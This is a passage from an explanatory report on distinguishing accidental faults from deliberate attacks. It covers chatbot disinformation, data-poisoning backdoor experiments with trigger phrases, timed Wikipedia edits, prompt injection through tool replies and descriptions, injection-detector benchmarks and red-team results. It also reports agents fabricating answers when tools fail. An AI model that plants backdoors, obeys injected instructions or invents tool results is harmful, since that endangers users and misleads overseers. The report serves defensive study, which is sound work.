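To measure whether the Pravda network has any effect, researchers could instead ask chatbots about equally obscure falsehoods, only some of which the network had published. If chatbots repeated both groups equally often, the network's pages would be making little difference. Repeating the test with web search switched off would help show whether a falsehood came from training or from a page the chatbot had just retrieved.

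These tests would still not prove that the operators wanted to reach chatbots. Internal instructions or payment records would be much stronger evidence. So would a web server that sends AI companies' data-collecting programs a different version of a page than it sends human visitors.

If someone invents a story to fool human readers and a chatbot repeats it, the story is still a deliberate falsehood, even though nobody was trying to manipulate the chatbot. Lawfare similarly distinguishes false stories that reach chatbots as a side effect from direct attempts to corrupt them.

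### How few planted documents are enough?

Planting pages in a model's training data is called data poisoning. The planted pages would be a tiny share of what a large model reads, so the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether poisoning could still work, in the largest experiment of its kind at the time. For the study, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, each with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns).

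The researchers wanted each model to write normally until a trigger phrase appeared, then produce gibberish. Each planted document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random word fragments. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 of these documents into the training data.

The attack worked at every model size with 250 planted documents, but not with 100. Training on far more clean text did not protect the larger models. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. A developer who checked only that less than 0.01% of the text was bad would accept up to about 60 times that amount.

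Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they further trained an existing model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. This time the trigger made the model comply with harmful requests. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many planted examples the attack needed.

These results do not show that 250 web pages could corrupt a leading chatbot. Thirteen billion parameters is small by current standards, and producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the behaviour would survive the safety training that chatbots normally receive.

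The study did not compare planted documents with accidental errors, but the design of the attack suggests why scattered errors should do less harm. If 250 web pages each contained a garbled passage in a random place, nothing consistent would come before the garbled text, and similar words would lead to normal sentences in billions of other passages. In the planted documents, the same rare phrase always comes before gibberish. Clean text hardly ever contains that phrase, so adding more clean text provides almost no counterexamples.

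An accidental error could have the same structure. If a program that converts documents to plain text fails on a certain rare symbol, it will produce many pages in which gibberish follows that symbol. A model trained on those pages might learn to produce gibberish after the symbol too. The consistent pattern would show that the errors had a common cause, but not that anyone intended them. Developers could check the original documents. If these are clean, a bug or an intruder corrupted the text during conversion or storage.

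### Origins, edit histories and timing

Timing can be better evidence of intent than content, because an honest mistake rarely depends on when someone collects the data. Wikipedia regularly publishes complete copies of its text, which AI developers use for training. An attacker who can predict when Wikipedia will copy an article can insert a falsehood just before. An editor may remove it within minutes, but the copy will still contain it. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2023 that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, according to Souly and colleagues.

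If honest errors are equally likely at any time in a 30-day month, about 0.02% of them will fall in the last ten minutes before the copy. If half of planted falsehoods fall in those ten minutes, a planted falsehood is about 2,000 times as likely as an honest error to appear then. Even if honest errors are 1,000 times as common overall, an error from those ten minutes is about twice as likely to be planted as honest. An attacker could hide by spreading the edits over the whole day before the copy, which would reduce the ratio from 2,000 to at most 30, but patrollers would then have more time to find each edit.

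Other records are easier to explain innocently:

| Evidence | Why it might suggest planting | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The same text on many sites | The sites conceal a common owner | Newspapers reprint an agency's report |
| One account makes the same false change in many articles | The editor is running a campaign | The editor has misunderstood one fact |
| An author restores a falsehood after a correction | The author knows that it is false | The author sincerely believes it |
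| A page changes after other sites have cited it | The publisher waited until people trusted it | The publisher made a routine update |

Like a signed sensor reading, a signed record of a page's origin can confirm who published it and when, but not that the content is true. An anonymous page is not necessarily planted, since many honest authors don't sign their work.

The origin of a falsehood matters most when several people have passed it on. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* describes how Wikipedia contributors cited Pravda sites, which could help material from sanctioned Russian outlets reach readers who would not otherwise have trusted it. Some of these contributors may have been propagandists, and others may not have recognised the site. If a contributor did not recognise it, a patroller who examined only the edit would correctly see an honest mistake,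 even if the claim had begun as a deliberate lie.

A chatbot could use much of this evidence, but only if its search tool supplies it. If the tool returns only the text of a page, the chatbot cannot see when the page last changed, who edited it or which other sites published the same words first.

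## How can an AI agent tell a broken tool from a hostile one?

A language-model agent can use tools to search the web, look up exchange rates, read email, run code or make payments. It usually sees only a tool's reply, not how the tool produced it.

### A tool call from request to reply

A tool call is a structured request that a language model writes and other software carries out. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay an $11,600 bill from a euro account. The software that runs the agent first gives the model a list of available tools. Many of these tools follow a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol. *TraceAegis* (2025) explains that each tool under this standard supplies a name, a description and a specification of its inputs.

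The model writes a call to a currency tool with the inputs "EUR" and "USD". The software sends the call to the tool's server, which returns a rate of 1.16 dollars per euro. The software adds this reply to the text the model reads next. The model calculates that the bill is €10,000 and calls a payment tool. *AttriGuard* (2026) describes this loop as ending when the model writes a message that contains no tool call.

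The model receives the user's request, the tool's description and the tool's reply as text in the same context. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) identifies this mixing of instructions and data as the basic difficulty in protecting agents.

Some accidental failures are obvious, such as when the server takes too long to reply (a timeout) or rejects a call because its owner has renamed an input. Others are silent. *Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)* (2026) gives the example of a reply that reads "Service under maintenance", which agents often take for the answer. *SilentProbe* (2026) describes a job-search service that returned a success code but no results for "internship". The service didn't accept that term, but an agent could easily conclude that there were no internships.

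Most of these failures have a hostile counterpart:

| What the agent receives | Honest cause | Hostile cause |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | An overloaded server | Someone blocks the connection |
| An old exchange rate | A stored copy that no longer updates | The tool's owner sends an old rate that favours a client |
| A wrong exchange rate | A bug swaps the two currencies | An intruder alters the number |
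| A description that doesn't match the tool | Outdated documentation | The owner misdescribes the tool so that agents will choose it |
| A reply that tells the agent to send the user's files to a stranger | Hardly any | Prompt injection |

### The clue in injected text

A prompt injection has to contain text that redirects the agent, and a fault rarely produces such text. A bug may turn 1.16 into 0.86, but it won't produce a request to forward the user's email. Such a request is therefore evidence of intent, which a sensor reading almost never provides. A false number from a tool doesn't provide it either, because a hostile tool and a tool with a bug can both return 0.86.

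Instructions in a tool's output are an imperfect clue that it is hostile. A genuine error message may include an instruction to log in again or use a different input, and an article about prompt injection may quote an example. An instruction is suspicious when it has nothing to do with the user's request.

Tool descriptions can contain instructions too, and the model reads them before it makes any call. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) cites the MCPTox benchmark, in which attacks through tool descriptions succeeded 72.8% of the time against the most susceptible agent. A description that merely exaggerates what a tool can do is harder to judge, because careless documentation looks the same.

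### Do agents notice wrong replies?

Agents notice error messages much more reliably than wrong values. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, ran six models on 24 tasks with tools such as a file system, a travel-booking service and a trading platform. In most runs, one tool call failed. Some failed calls gave an explicit error, while others seemed to succeed but returned wrong data, such as a number changed by 20 to 60%.

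The agents reported a problem in 91.3% of the runs where the tool returned an explicit error, 58.8% of those where it returned a wrong value, and 26.8% of those where the call worked. A report was therefore only about 2.2 times as likely after a wrong value as after a correct one, which makes it weak evidence of an error and no evidence of an attack. When Kraishan instructed two of the models to check every result, their detection of wrong values barely changed, from 60.6% to 59.6%.

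Undetected tool errors can make an agent's final answer wrong. Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, gave agents small data tables to analyse and altered what the tools returned but left the tables intact. In one example, the tool gave the right revenue figure but attached it to the wrong shop. On 118 tasks, the altered outputs lowered the success rate by 26 to 39 percentage points, depending on the software that ran the agent.

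The model also mattered. With the same agent software, success on 34 numerical tasks fell from 100% to 32% for GPT-5.4-mini, but only to 68% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Neither study included the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better. The results apply to both bugs and attacks, because Tao and Yin's altered replies contained no instructions and resembled ordinary mistakes such as wrong units.

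An agent can also invent a result when a tool fails. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) tested nine types of fault on 30 tasks. Depending on the model, agents recovered correctly in 19 to 68% of the runs with a fault and confidently made up an answer in 6 to 26%. Fabrication was most common when part of the data was missing from the tool's reply, at up to 38%. A user who sees a strange exchange rate should therefore check the log of tool calls first, because the tool may never have returned that number.

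### How well do detectors find injected text?

A common defence against prompt injection is a detector, a small model that reads each tool reply and blocks suspicious ones. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compares fifteen detectors on three benchmarks. BIPIA hides instructions in emails, tables and code. AgentDojo simulates an agent's work with email, banking, travel and workplace chat. The third, τ-bench, simulates customer service, and Liu added injections to its product names.

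The table gives detection rates for four detectors at a threshold that flags 1% of harmless text. The last column uses each detector's default threshold and counts a task as blocked if the detector flags any harmless reply in it.

| Detector | BIPIA attacks detected | AgentDojo attacks detected | τ-bench attacks detected | Harmless AgentDojo tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 59.8% |
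| Prismor-1.5B | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 17.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 2.1% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100% | 0% |

PIGuard's training data included complete BIPIA inputs, which helps explain its high score on BIPIA. But PIGuard gave the harmless reply "Password updated." the highest possible suspicion score. Horizon-Labs was trained on text that resembled tool replies, and it did best on both agent benchmarks even though Liu found no overlap between its training data and the tests. A developer should therefore test a detector on replies from the agent's own tools.

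If only one reply in 10,000 contains an injection, a detector that finds 82% of injections and flags 1% of harmless replies raises about 120 false alarms for each injection it catches. Liu also used fixed attacks, so someone who adapted an attack to a particular detector would probably succeed more often.

The agent's own model may also ignore an injected instruction. Anthropic's safety report on Claude Fable 5.1, a 2026 model, includes results from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1, 9.2% against the most robust model from another company, and between 24% and 53% against most of the others.

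Attacks succeeded far more often when Gray Swan trained a program to carry them out. It trained the program on 40 coding scenarios and then gave it 200 attempts at each. The program succeeded in 56.9% of attempts against Fable 5.1, and in 12.8% when Anthropic switched on detectors that inspect tool replies. Even with the detectors, at least one attempt succeeded in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

All the attacks that succeeded without detectors did so against an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which takes over when a separate safety filter blocks a request, so an agent's resistance depends on the whole system and not just its main model. The test was deliberately harsh, since real attackers rarely get to practise on the exact task. The results don't include the detectors' false-alarm rate, so they don't show how much harmless work the detectors would interrupt.

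### Tests that include both causes

Mazumder and Lia's *AgentCheck* comes closest to testing faults and attacks together. It has 120 scenarios, split equally among obvious tool failures, silent data problems and attacks. Five agents tried each scenario, giving 200 runs per category.

| Group | Examples | Runs passed |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious tool failures | Timeouts, refused permission | 184 of 200 (92%) |
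| Silent data problems | Stale, contradictory or empty replies | 95 of 200 (48%) |
| Attacks | Injected instructions, planted false facts | 184 of 200 (92%) |

In one scenario, a user asked for India's current population and the tool returned the 2011 census figure, labelled with its year. Three of the five agents presented it as current. By contrast, agents repeated a planted false fact in only one of 50 runs. The planted facts may have been less plausible than an old census figure, so this doesn't mean that the agents recognised malice.

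An agent passes these tests by handling the reply safely, without having to say what caused the problem. *More Vulnerable than You Think* (2025) also combines errors with attacks, but the errors are the agent's own, such as choosing the wrong tool. *TraceAegis* distinguishes malicious manipulation from harmless deviations in its definitions. No published benchmark seems to score agents on telling a broken tool from a hostile one. A fair benchmark would have to supply evidence beyond the reply, such as server logs or a second source.

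### An implausible exchange rate

For the earlier bill of $11,600, the currency tool might return a rate of 0.86 dollars per euro, although the rate was 1.16 the day before. The agent would then pay €13,488 instead of €10,000, and whoever sent the bill would gain €3,488.

The number itself suggests a bug, because 1 divided by 1.16 is about 0.86. The tool may have returned the value of a dollar in euros. But an attacker could choose 0.86 for exactly that reason, so that the theft would look like a mistake. The agent can run four checks:

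| Check | Result | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the call | 1.16 | The error was temporary, probably a glitch, though an attacker can also alter a single reply |
| Repeat the call | 0.86 | A lasting bug, a stored copy of the bad reply, or a continuing attack |
| Ask a second source | 1.16 | The first tool is probably wrong, for either reason |
| Ask a second source | 0.86 | The euro really has collapsed, or both sources share an error or an attacker |
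| Ask for a rate the agent already knows | Wrong | A widespread error, which is more typical of a bug |
| Ask for a rate the agent already knows | Right | A narrow bug, or a tool that gives false answers only when it matters |
| Check the tool's identity | It has changed | An impostor, or a routine update |
| Check the tool's identity | It is unchanged | Probably no impostor, but a bug, a dishonest owner or an intruder on the server remains possible |

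Repeating the call is easy and often gets the right answer. When Tao and Yin altered only one reply, letting an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 redo the whole task raised its success rate from 89% to 100%, but roughly doubled the time, from 17 to 36 seconds. Repetition can't fix a lasting error, though. In a separate test where every relevant reply was wrong, none of 48 second attempts succeeded. Mazumder and Lia found the same contrast in their weakest agent. Automatic retries raised its score on timeouts from 3 to 10 out of 10, while its score on stale data went from 4 to 3.

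A second source helps only if it is independent of the first. Two currency tools may buy their rates from the same company, just as many websites may copy one false claim. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) therefore tells agents to look for a different source with a substantially different query instead of repeating the first query. If the agent finds a reliable rate of 1.16, it can pay the right amount without knowing why the first tool was wrong.

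The question with a known answer gives more evidence about the cause. The agent might ask for last month's rate, which it has on file. Suppose 80% of currency-swapping bugs would also make this answer wrong, but only 10% of attackers would let it be wrong. A wrong answer then makes an attack eight times less likely relative to a bug, and a right answer makes it 4.5 times more likely. If there were 1,000 bugs for every attack to begin with, there would still be about 220 bugs for every attack after a right answer.

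A hostile tool can also pass such a test on purpose. In *Trust No Tool*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of tools that behave normally while an agent tries them out and cause harm only when the final call meets hidden conditions. A correct answer about last month's rate therefore doesn't show that the tool is safe. The test works better if the query looks like a real payment, with nothing to mark it as a test.

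The software can check the tool's identity by verifying the server's digital certificate and comparing the tool's description with the version the developer approved. Descriptions often change after an update, but if the new text includes an instruction to send payment details to an unrelated address, an attack is by far the most likely explanation. Of the four checks, only this one could reveal instructions as well as wrong numbers.

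### Limiting what a reply can make an agent do

Developers can also restrict an agent's actions, so that a bad reply does less harm whatever its cause. The simplest restriction, least privilege, gives the agent only the tools and data that its task requires. For example, an agent without access to email can't forward it, even if it follows an injected instruction to do so. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) enforced such limits with seL4, a small operating-system kernel, on AgentDojo's banking and chat tasks. Attacks on GPT-4o mini succeeded in 6 to 7% of cases, compared with 46 to 49% without the limits. But someone has to predict which tools a task will need.

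CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, separates instructions from data more strictly. One model sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. Another model reads the tool replies and extracts values such as the exchange rate, but can't call tools. Ordinary software carries out the plan, tracks where each value came from, and checks rules before each action. An instruction hidden in the currency tool's reply can't add a second payment, because the plan was complete before the reply arrived.

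In its designers' tests, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without it. Some tasks don't suit the design. For example, if a user asks the agent to do whatever a colleague's email requests, the agent can't write the plan until it has read the email.

Blocking suspicious replies can reduce task completion much more. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that GPT-4o completed 61% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack without a defence, but only 32% with an injection detector. Repeating the user's request after each tool reply instead raised completion to 70%. Even a perfect defence would not reach 100% on this test, because some injected text replaces information the agent needs.

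Another approach is to check each action just before the agent takes it. Yan and colleagues trained models to do this from the agent's earlier exchanges with the tool. The best model let through 4.2% of the harmful calls and rejected 5.0% of the normal ones. It might reject fewer normal calls in ordinary use, because Yan and colleagues designed the normal calls to resemble the harmful ones. But the method's overall score fell from 84.2 to 56.9 out of 100 on unfamiliar types of task.

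Anthropic combines a check on actions with detectors that scan tool replies. In tests on 110 web-browsing scenarios, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 2.6% of attempts without these safeguards and in none with them.

Restrictions on instructions do little about false data. CaMeL would still divide $11,600 by 0.86 and pay €13,488, because its plan is correct. When attackers injected misleading data instead of instructions, CaMeL's separation of the two models only cut their success rate from 49.1% to 25.0%, according to *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026). To stop the overpayment, the agent needs a rule about the amount, such as asking the user to approve any payment more than 5% above what yesterday's rate would give. That rule would catch the false rate whether it came from a bug or a thief.

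## Can a system tolerate bad data without knowing its cause?

An agent that asks for approval of unusual payments doesn't need to know why an exchange rate is wrong. The same is true of any system that works properly as long as at most f of its sources are bad, whatever values those sources send. An accidental error is one of the values they could send, so the system withstands accidents as well as attacks. Nobody has to judge intent, a task that took investigators months or years in some of the cases described earlier. An attacker also gains nothing by imitating a fault, because the system treats the two alike.

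For example, an agent could ask five independent currency services for the dollar value of a euro and use the median, the middle value when the rates are in order.

| Rates received | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 1.14, 1.15, 1.16, 1.17, 1.18 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 1.14, 1.15, 1.16, 1.17, 100 | 20.92 | 1.16 |
| 1.14, 1.15, 1.16, 100, 100 | 40.69 | 1.16 |
| 1.14, 1.15, 100, 100, 100 | 60.46 | 100 |

One bad service can shift the mean by any amount, but the median stays within the range of the good rates until a third service goes bad. Two bad services can still move it slightly. If they replace the two lowest rates with 100, the median becomes 1.18, and if they replace the two highest with 0.01, it becomes 1.14. The agent would then pay between €9,831 and €10,175 for the $11,600 bill, instead of €10,000.

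Methods for tolerating bad data without knowing its cause come from robust statistics, the study of methods that a few bad values cannot ruin. A method's breakdown point is the share of arbitrary values it can withstand, which is zero for the mean and almost half for the median. The Huber norm, which ECMWF uses to limit the influence of outliers, comes from the same field.

### Crash faults and Byzantine faults

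The number of sources a system needs depends on how they can fail. In a crash fault, a source stops and sends nothing more. If sources can fail only this way, any answer that arrives is correct, so f + 1 sources are enough to tolerate f failures. In a Byzantine fault, a source may do anything, including sending different values to different recipients. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), in which generals must agree on a plan although some are traitors.

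Suppose a sensor sends its reading to two computers that have to act on the same value. Computer 1 receives 10 from the sensor, but computer 2 reports that the sensor sent it 20. Either computer 2 is bad or the sensor sent two different values. Computer 1 has to use 10 if the sensor is good, and because it can't tell which one is bad, it must use 10 whenever it sees these messages. By the same reasoning, computer 2 must use 20 if the sensor sent it 20. A bad sensor can therefore make two good computers act on different values.

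Adding a third computer solves the problem. If the sensor is good and sends 10 to everyone, each good computer gets 10 from the sensor and 10 from the other good computer, which outvotes anything the bad one sends. If the sensor is bad and sends 10, 20 and 30, the three good computers exchange these values, get the same list, and all use the median, 20. Lamport and colleagues proved that, without signatures, tolerating f Byzantine faults takes at least 3f + 1 participants, counting the sender, so one fault takes at least four participants and two take at least seven.

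Hardware that nobody has tampered with can also behave like a traitor. Lamport and colleagues describe a faulty device that sends a borderline signal, which some processors read as 0 and others as 1. A designer who planned only for simple accidents might overlook this fault, but protection against traitors covers it.

Signatures make agreement easier. If nobody can forge the sensor's signature, computer 2 can't falsely claim that the sensor reported 20, and the computers can detect a sensor that signs both 10 and 20. Good participants can then agree no matter how many of the others are bad. But they may still agree on a false value, since a sensor can sign a wrong reading.

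### Combining ranges from several sensors

A system needs more than one sensor to protect against false measurements. *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors* (Marzullo, 1990) introduced interval fusion, the older method that Park and colleagues compared with their detector. Each sensor reports a range that should contain the true value. Suppose sensor A reports 9–11, B reports 10–12 and C reports 14–16, and at most one of them is bad. At least two of the ranges must then contain the true value. Only A and B overlap, so the combined range is 10–11. C must be bad because its range lies outside the combined range, but the method doesn't show whether it failed or was manipulated.

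When each of n sensors reports a range and at most f sensors are bad, the combined range runs from the smallest to the largest value that lies in at least n − f of the reported ranges. Rushby (2002), in *Formal Verification of Marzullo's Sensor Fusion Interval*, used proof-checking software to confirm that this combined range always contains the true value if no more than f sensors are bad. The proof makes no assumption about which ranges the bad sensors report.

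An attacker can still make the result less precise. An attacker who controls C and knows the other two ranges can make C report 12–14. The value 12 then lies in both B's and C's ranges, so the combined range grows to 10–12, and either A or C could be the bad sensor. If C reports 0–100, the combined range becomes 9–12, which is wider than either good sensor's range. The combined range is guaranteed to be no wider than at least one good sensor's range only if fewer than a third of the sensors are bad.

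Rushby also points out that a tiny change in one sensor can make the combined range jump. If C's range moves from 12.1–14.1 to 12–14, the top of the combined range jumps from 11 to 12, which could jolt a machine that relies on it. A later method by Schmid and Schossmaier avoids such jumps, though its range is sometimes wider. When at most one sensor is bad, it uses the second-highest lower end and the second-lowest upper end, which gives 10–12 both before and after C's move.

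### Why recovery takes twice as many spare sensors

Some systems must work out quantities that their sensors don't measure directly, such as a car's speed from a series of positions. Engineers call a system observable if a history of readings is enough to determine its state, meaning all the quantities of interest. If an attacker may have corrupted any s sensors, a linear system without noise can recover its state only if it remains observable after any 2s sensors are removed. *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (2013) proves that this condition is also sufficient.

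Suppose four thermometers in a tank read 10, 10, 15 and 15 °C, and up to two of them may be bad. Either the two that read 10 are bad or the two that read 15 are. Every thermometer is bad under one of these explanations, so none can be used to choose between them. A fifth thermometer reading 10 would settle the question, because a true temperature of 15 would then require three bad thermometers. More generally, if up to s of a system's p sensors may be bad, two competing explanations can each involve a different set of s bad sensors. Only the sensors that are good under both explanations can be used to choose between them, and there may be as few as p − 2s of these. *A Satisfiability Modulo Theory Approach to Secure State Reconstruction* (2015) uses this argument in its proof for a class of nonlinear systems.

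The kind of sensor matters as well as the number. Suppose a car has three position sensors and two speedometers. Position readings over time also give the car's speed, but a speedometer can't show where the car started. Removing any two sensors leaves at least one position sensor, so the car can recover from one corrupted sensor. To recover from two, it would have to remain observable after losing any four. Those four could include all three position sensors, so adding even ten more speedometers wouldn't help.

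Real sensors also have noise, so good ones never agree exactly. In *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise*, Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues (2015) therefore look for a set of sensors whose readings over a period of time fit the estimate calculated from them. With 20 sensors, five of them possibly bad, there are 15,504 sets of 15 to consider, so they also developed a faster way to search.

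Researchers have proved that no method can guarantee better accuracy than the least accurate set of sensors an attacker might leave intact. Suppose one thermometer has a typical error of 0.1 °C and two others have errors of 1 °C. Combining all three gives an error of about 0.1 °C. If the attacker disables the best one, combining the other two gives an error of about 0.7 °C, even if the operator knows which one to ignore.

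### Filters that limit the influence of each reading

Some recent methods limit the damage from bad readings without first deciding which sensors are bad. Reimann and Reich (2026), in *Robust Ensemble Kalman Filtering Under Observation Noise Misspecification*, modify the Kalman filter, a standard method that combines a forecast with new readings and weights each by its expected error. For a single reading, their default setting multiplies the normal weight by

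2 / (1 + d²)

where d is the distance between the reading and the forecast, in standard deviations. A reading that matches the forecast gets twice its normal weight, one with a d of 3 gets a fifth, and one with a d of 10 gets about 2%. The filter also adjusts the reading itself, but its total influence still fades to zero as the distance grows.

Reimann and Reich assume random errors. Most readings in their simulations had normal noise, but up to a quarter of the sets of readings had noise up to 27.5 times as large. They tested the filters on a chaotic model with 40 variables, a common stand-in for the atmosphere. With normal noise, the ordinary filter's 90% ranges contained the true value 92% of the time. With extra noise, the median across all the levels they tested was 12%. The new filter's figures were 92% and 91%, and it was only slightly less accurate than the ordinary one when the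 noise was normal.

The limit on a single reading's influence holds for any value, including one chosen by an attacker. But an attacker can send moderate errors repeatedly. In a separate target-tracking test, both the new filter and an earlier robust filter did worst when errors were frequent but moderate. Those errors were random and tended to cancel out, whereas an attacker could make them all go in the same direction.

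By contrast, Das, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2025), in *Algorithmic detection of false data injection attacks in cyber-physical systems*, assume an adversary who can add errors of any form. Their method raises an alarm but doesn't correct the estimate. Their guarantee against false alarms covers attackers who act intermittently, and their guarantee against missed attacks holds only if the false values are large enough. Neither study proves that a filter stays accurate under a persistent attack.

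### The cost of tolerance

Extra sources cost money, and the numbers rise quickly:

| What the system has to do | Sources needed for f bad ones | f = 1 | f = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get an answer when sources can only crash | f + 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Keep the median within the range of the good readings | 2f + 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Agree on a value without signatures | 3f + 1 | 4 | 7 |

The number of messages rises even faster. Four participants exchange nine messages to agree on one value by the method in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, and seven exchange 156. Designers can get by with fewer messages if they assume that components fail only by crashing, but Lamport and colleagues warn against this assumption where a system must be extremely reliable.

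Existing instruments can sometimes provide the extra readings. A car's satellite receiver, wheel sensors and inertial sensors can all supply its speed, and Marzullo notes that a pressure gauge can serve as a thermometer if the gas laws link pressure and temperature. Using existing instruments is cheaper than buying duplicates, and instruments of different kinds are less likely to fail together. This approach doesn't help much at a remote weather station with a single barometer.

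Another objection is that a wide range may be too vague to act on. If two of the sensors A, B and C could be bad, the original ranges would combine to 9–16. But the system can often choose the safer action. In Marzullo's example, a reaction vessel may explode if its pressure gets too high, so the relief valve should open if any pressure in the range exceeds the limit. If a catalyst is safe only above a certain pressure, the system should add it only if the whole range is above that pressure. The valve will sometimes open unnecessarily, but a narrow, false range could lead to an explosion. This reply is weaker when every action carries a serious risk, such as when a plane must either climb or descend.

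Robust methods can also discard true extremes. Suppose five barometers in a region read 990, 989, 988, 965 and 963 hPa because a small, deep storm covers two of them. The median, 988, misses the storm. Comparing instruments that measure the same thing avoids this problem, since the median of three barometers at the storm's centre would be about 963. Where a forecaster has only one barometer in each place, no formula can always keep the true extremes and remove the false ones. Reimann and Reich caution that strict rejection works only when reliable observations are plentiful, because a chaotic system needs frequent corrections.

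Park and colleagues object that treating faults and attacks alike can make a system give up on a useful sensor. A satellite receiver that fails in a tunnel will soon recover, so the car should keep using it. Their transient fault model allows for such temporary failures. Interval fusion can also allow for them by calculating a new range each time, so the receiver counts again as soon as its readings agree with the others. Marzullo allows for sensors that recover, provided that no more than f different sensors fail while the system is collecting its readings.

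### How many bad sources to plan for

A system that tolerates up to a fixed number of bad sensors doesn't need to diagnose them while it runs, but its designers have to choose that number, and the choice depends on the causes they expect. Suppose seven thermometers each give a bad reading 1% of the time, independently. The median fails only if at least four are bad together, which happens about once in three million readings. Now suppose all seven send their data through the same gateway, and an intruder controls it 0.1% of the time. The median is then about 3,000 times as likely to fail because of the intruder as because of independent faults. Adding more thermometers to the same gateway would reduce only the risk from independent faults.

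Accidents can exceed the limit in the same way. The programming error that repeated old temperatures at dozens of weather stations in 2008 would have corrupted a median of those stations' readings. Sensors may also share a supplier, a software update or a location. Designers can plan for the loss of a whole group. If three suppliers made three, two and two of the seven thermometers, the median can tolerate a flaw in any one supplier's products, but not if one supplier made four. Designers have to repeat this check for every shared part, including ones they may not know about. Marzullo assumes that sensors fail independently but acknowledges that a set of sensors that does so can be difficult to build.

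Attackers make it harder to choose how many bad sources a system should tolerate, because they can look for parts that several sources share and keep going until they control enough sources to exceed that limit. Maintenance records show how often sensors have failed together by accident, but not how many an intruder could compromise.

Coordination also affects how many sensors a system needs. Liu (2025), in *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks*, argues that recovery is possible with fewer sensors than the 2s rule requires. If four thermometers read 10, 10, 15 and 23 °C and two of them are bad, 10 is probably correct, provided the bad ones are unlikely to agree. It is reasonable to assume this for independent faults, and Liu considers it very hard for attackers to prevent recovery. But an attacker who controls both bad thermometers can make them both read 15, leaving a tie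 between two readings of 10 and two of 15. The 2s rule still holds for attackers who coordinate their false readings.

The kind of signature a system needs also depends on the expected cause of bad data. Lamport and colleagues describe a simple signature that protects against random malfunctions. The sender multiplies the message by a secret odd number, divides the result by a power of two, and uses the remainder as the signature. If the divisor is 2³², a random malfunction has about one chance in four billion of producing the right signature. But an attacker can often work out the secret number from a single message, so stopping one requires proper cryptography. With a divisor of 16, for example, a message of 3 with a signature of 15 reveals that the secret number is 5.

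## Should a system respond differently to a fault and an attack?

A system that outvotes a bad sensor can keep running without a diagnosis, but someone still has to deal with the sensor. A technician can replace it if it has worn out, but replacing it won't help if an intruder is falsifying its readings on the network, because the new sensor's readings will be falsified too.

In 2020 interviews by Ahmed and colleagues, 18 of 19 people had no method for telling a fault from an attack. The group included researchers at test plants for water and electricity, specialists in industrial security, and engineers at steel and water plants.

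The interviewees quoted in the paper wanted systems to respond differently to faults and attacks. One said there was "no need to shut the whole system" when the cause might be a fault. Another expected that recognising a fault immediately would shorten the investigation, and a third said a fault might not need forensic work. For serious faults, the engineers from production plants fit spare parts or switch to a backup process line.

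The nineteen people Ahmed and colleagues asked, several of them security researchers, are a small and selected sample of those who run such plants. They quote only four answers and don't report how many people favoured responding differently to faults and attacks. They also asked what people would do if an algorithm told them the cause was a fault, and someone who would respond differently to a known fault might not do so if the diagnosis were only a guess.

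### Three views

One view is that operators should respond differently to faults and attacks from the start. In their companion paper on replay attacks, Zhang and colleagues argue that replacing a communication cable can fix a physical fault but won't stop an attacker, whereas new firewalls and communication protocols can help prevent attacks. They think shutting down a system under attack may be better than trying to fix it while the attacker is still active.

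Responding differently to a fault and an attack makes sense when the cause is clear, for example when investigators have found malware. But operators usually have the least evidence when the alarm first sounds. In the oilfield simulation, the classifier got the cause of most attacks wrong at that point, so an operator who chose a response immediately would often have chosen the wrong one.

Another view is that the first step should be the same for a fault and an attack, and only the follow-up should differ. The operator might switch to a backup sensor, save the records and then investigate. This avoids acting on a guess about the cause, but it may give an intruder several more hours inside the system.

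Treating every unexplained anomaly as an attack until someone shows otherwise is the most cautious policy, but it has risks. It guards against attackers who imitate faults, and a missed attack may be far more expensive than an unnecessary shutdown. However, Ahmed and colleagues report that faults are fairly frequent and warn that mistaking them for attacks could cause panic, shut down whole units and lead to huge losses. Staff who had been through dozens of false emergencies would probably also take the next one less seriously.

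### What each measure does

Some measures help whatever the cause, while others can make things worse if the operator has misjudged it:

| Measure | If the cause is a fault | If the cause is an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Repair or replace the sensor | Usually solves the problem | May leave the intruder in place and destroy evidence |
| Recalibrate the sensor | Corrects a bias or drift | May build the attacker's error into the settings |
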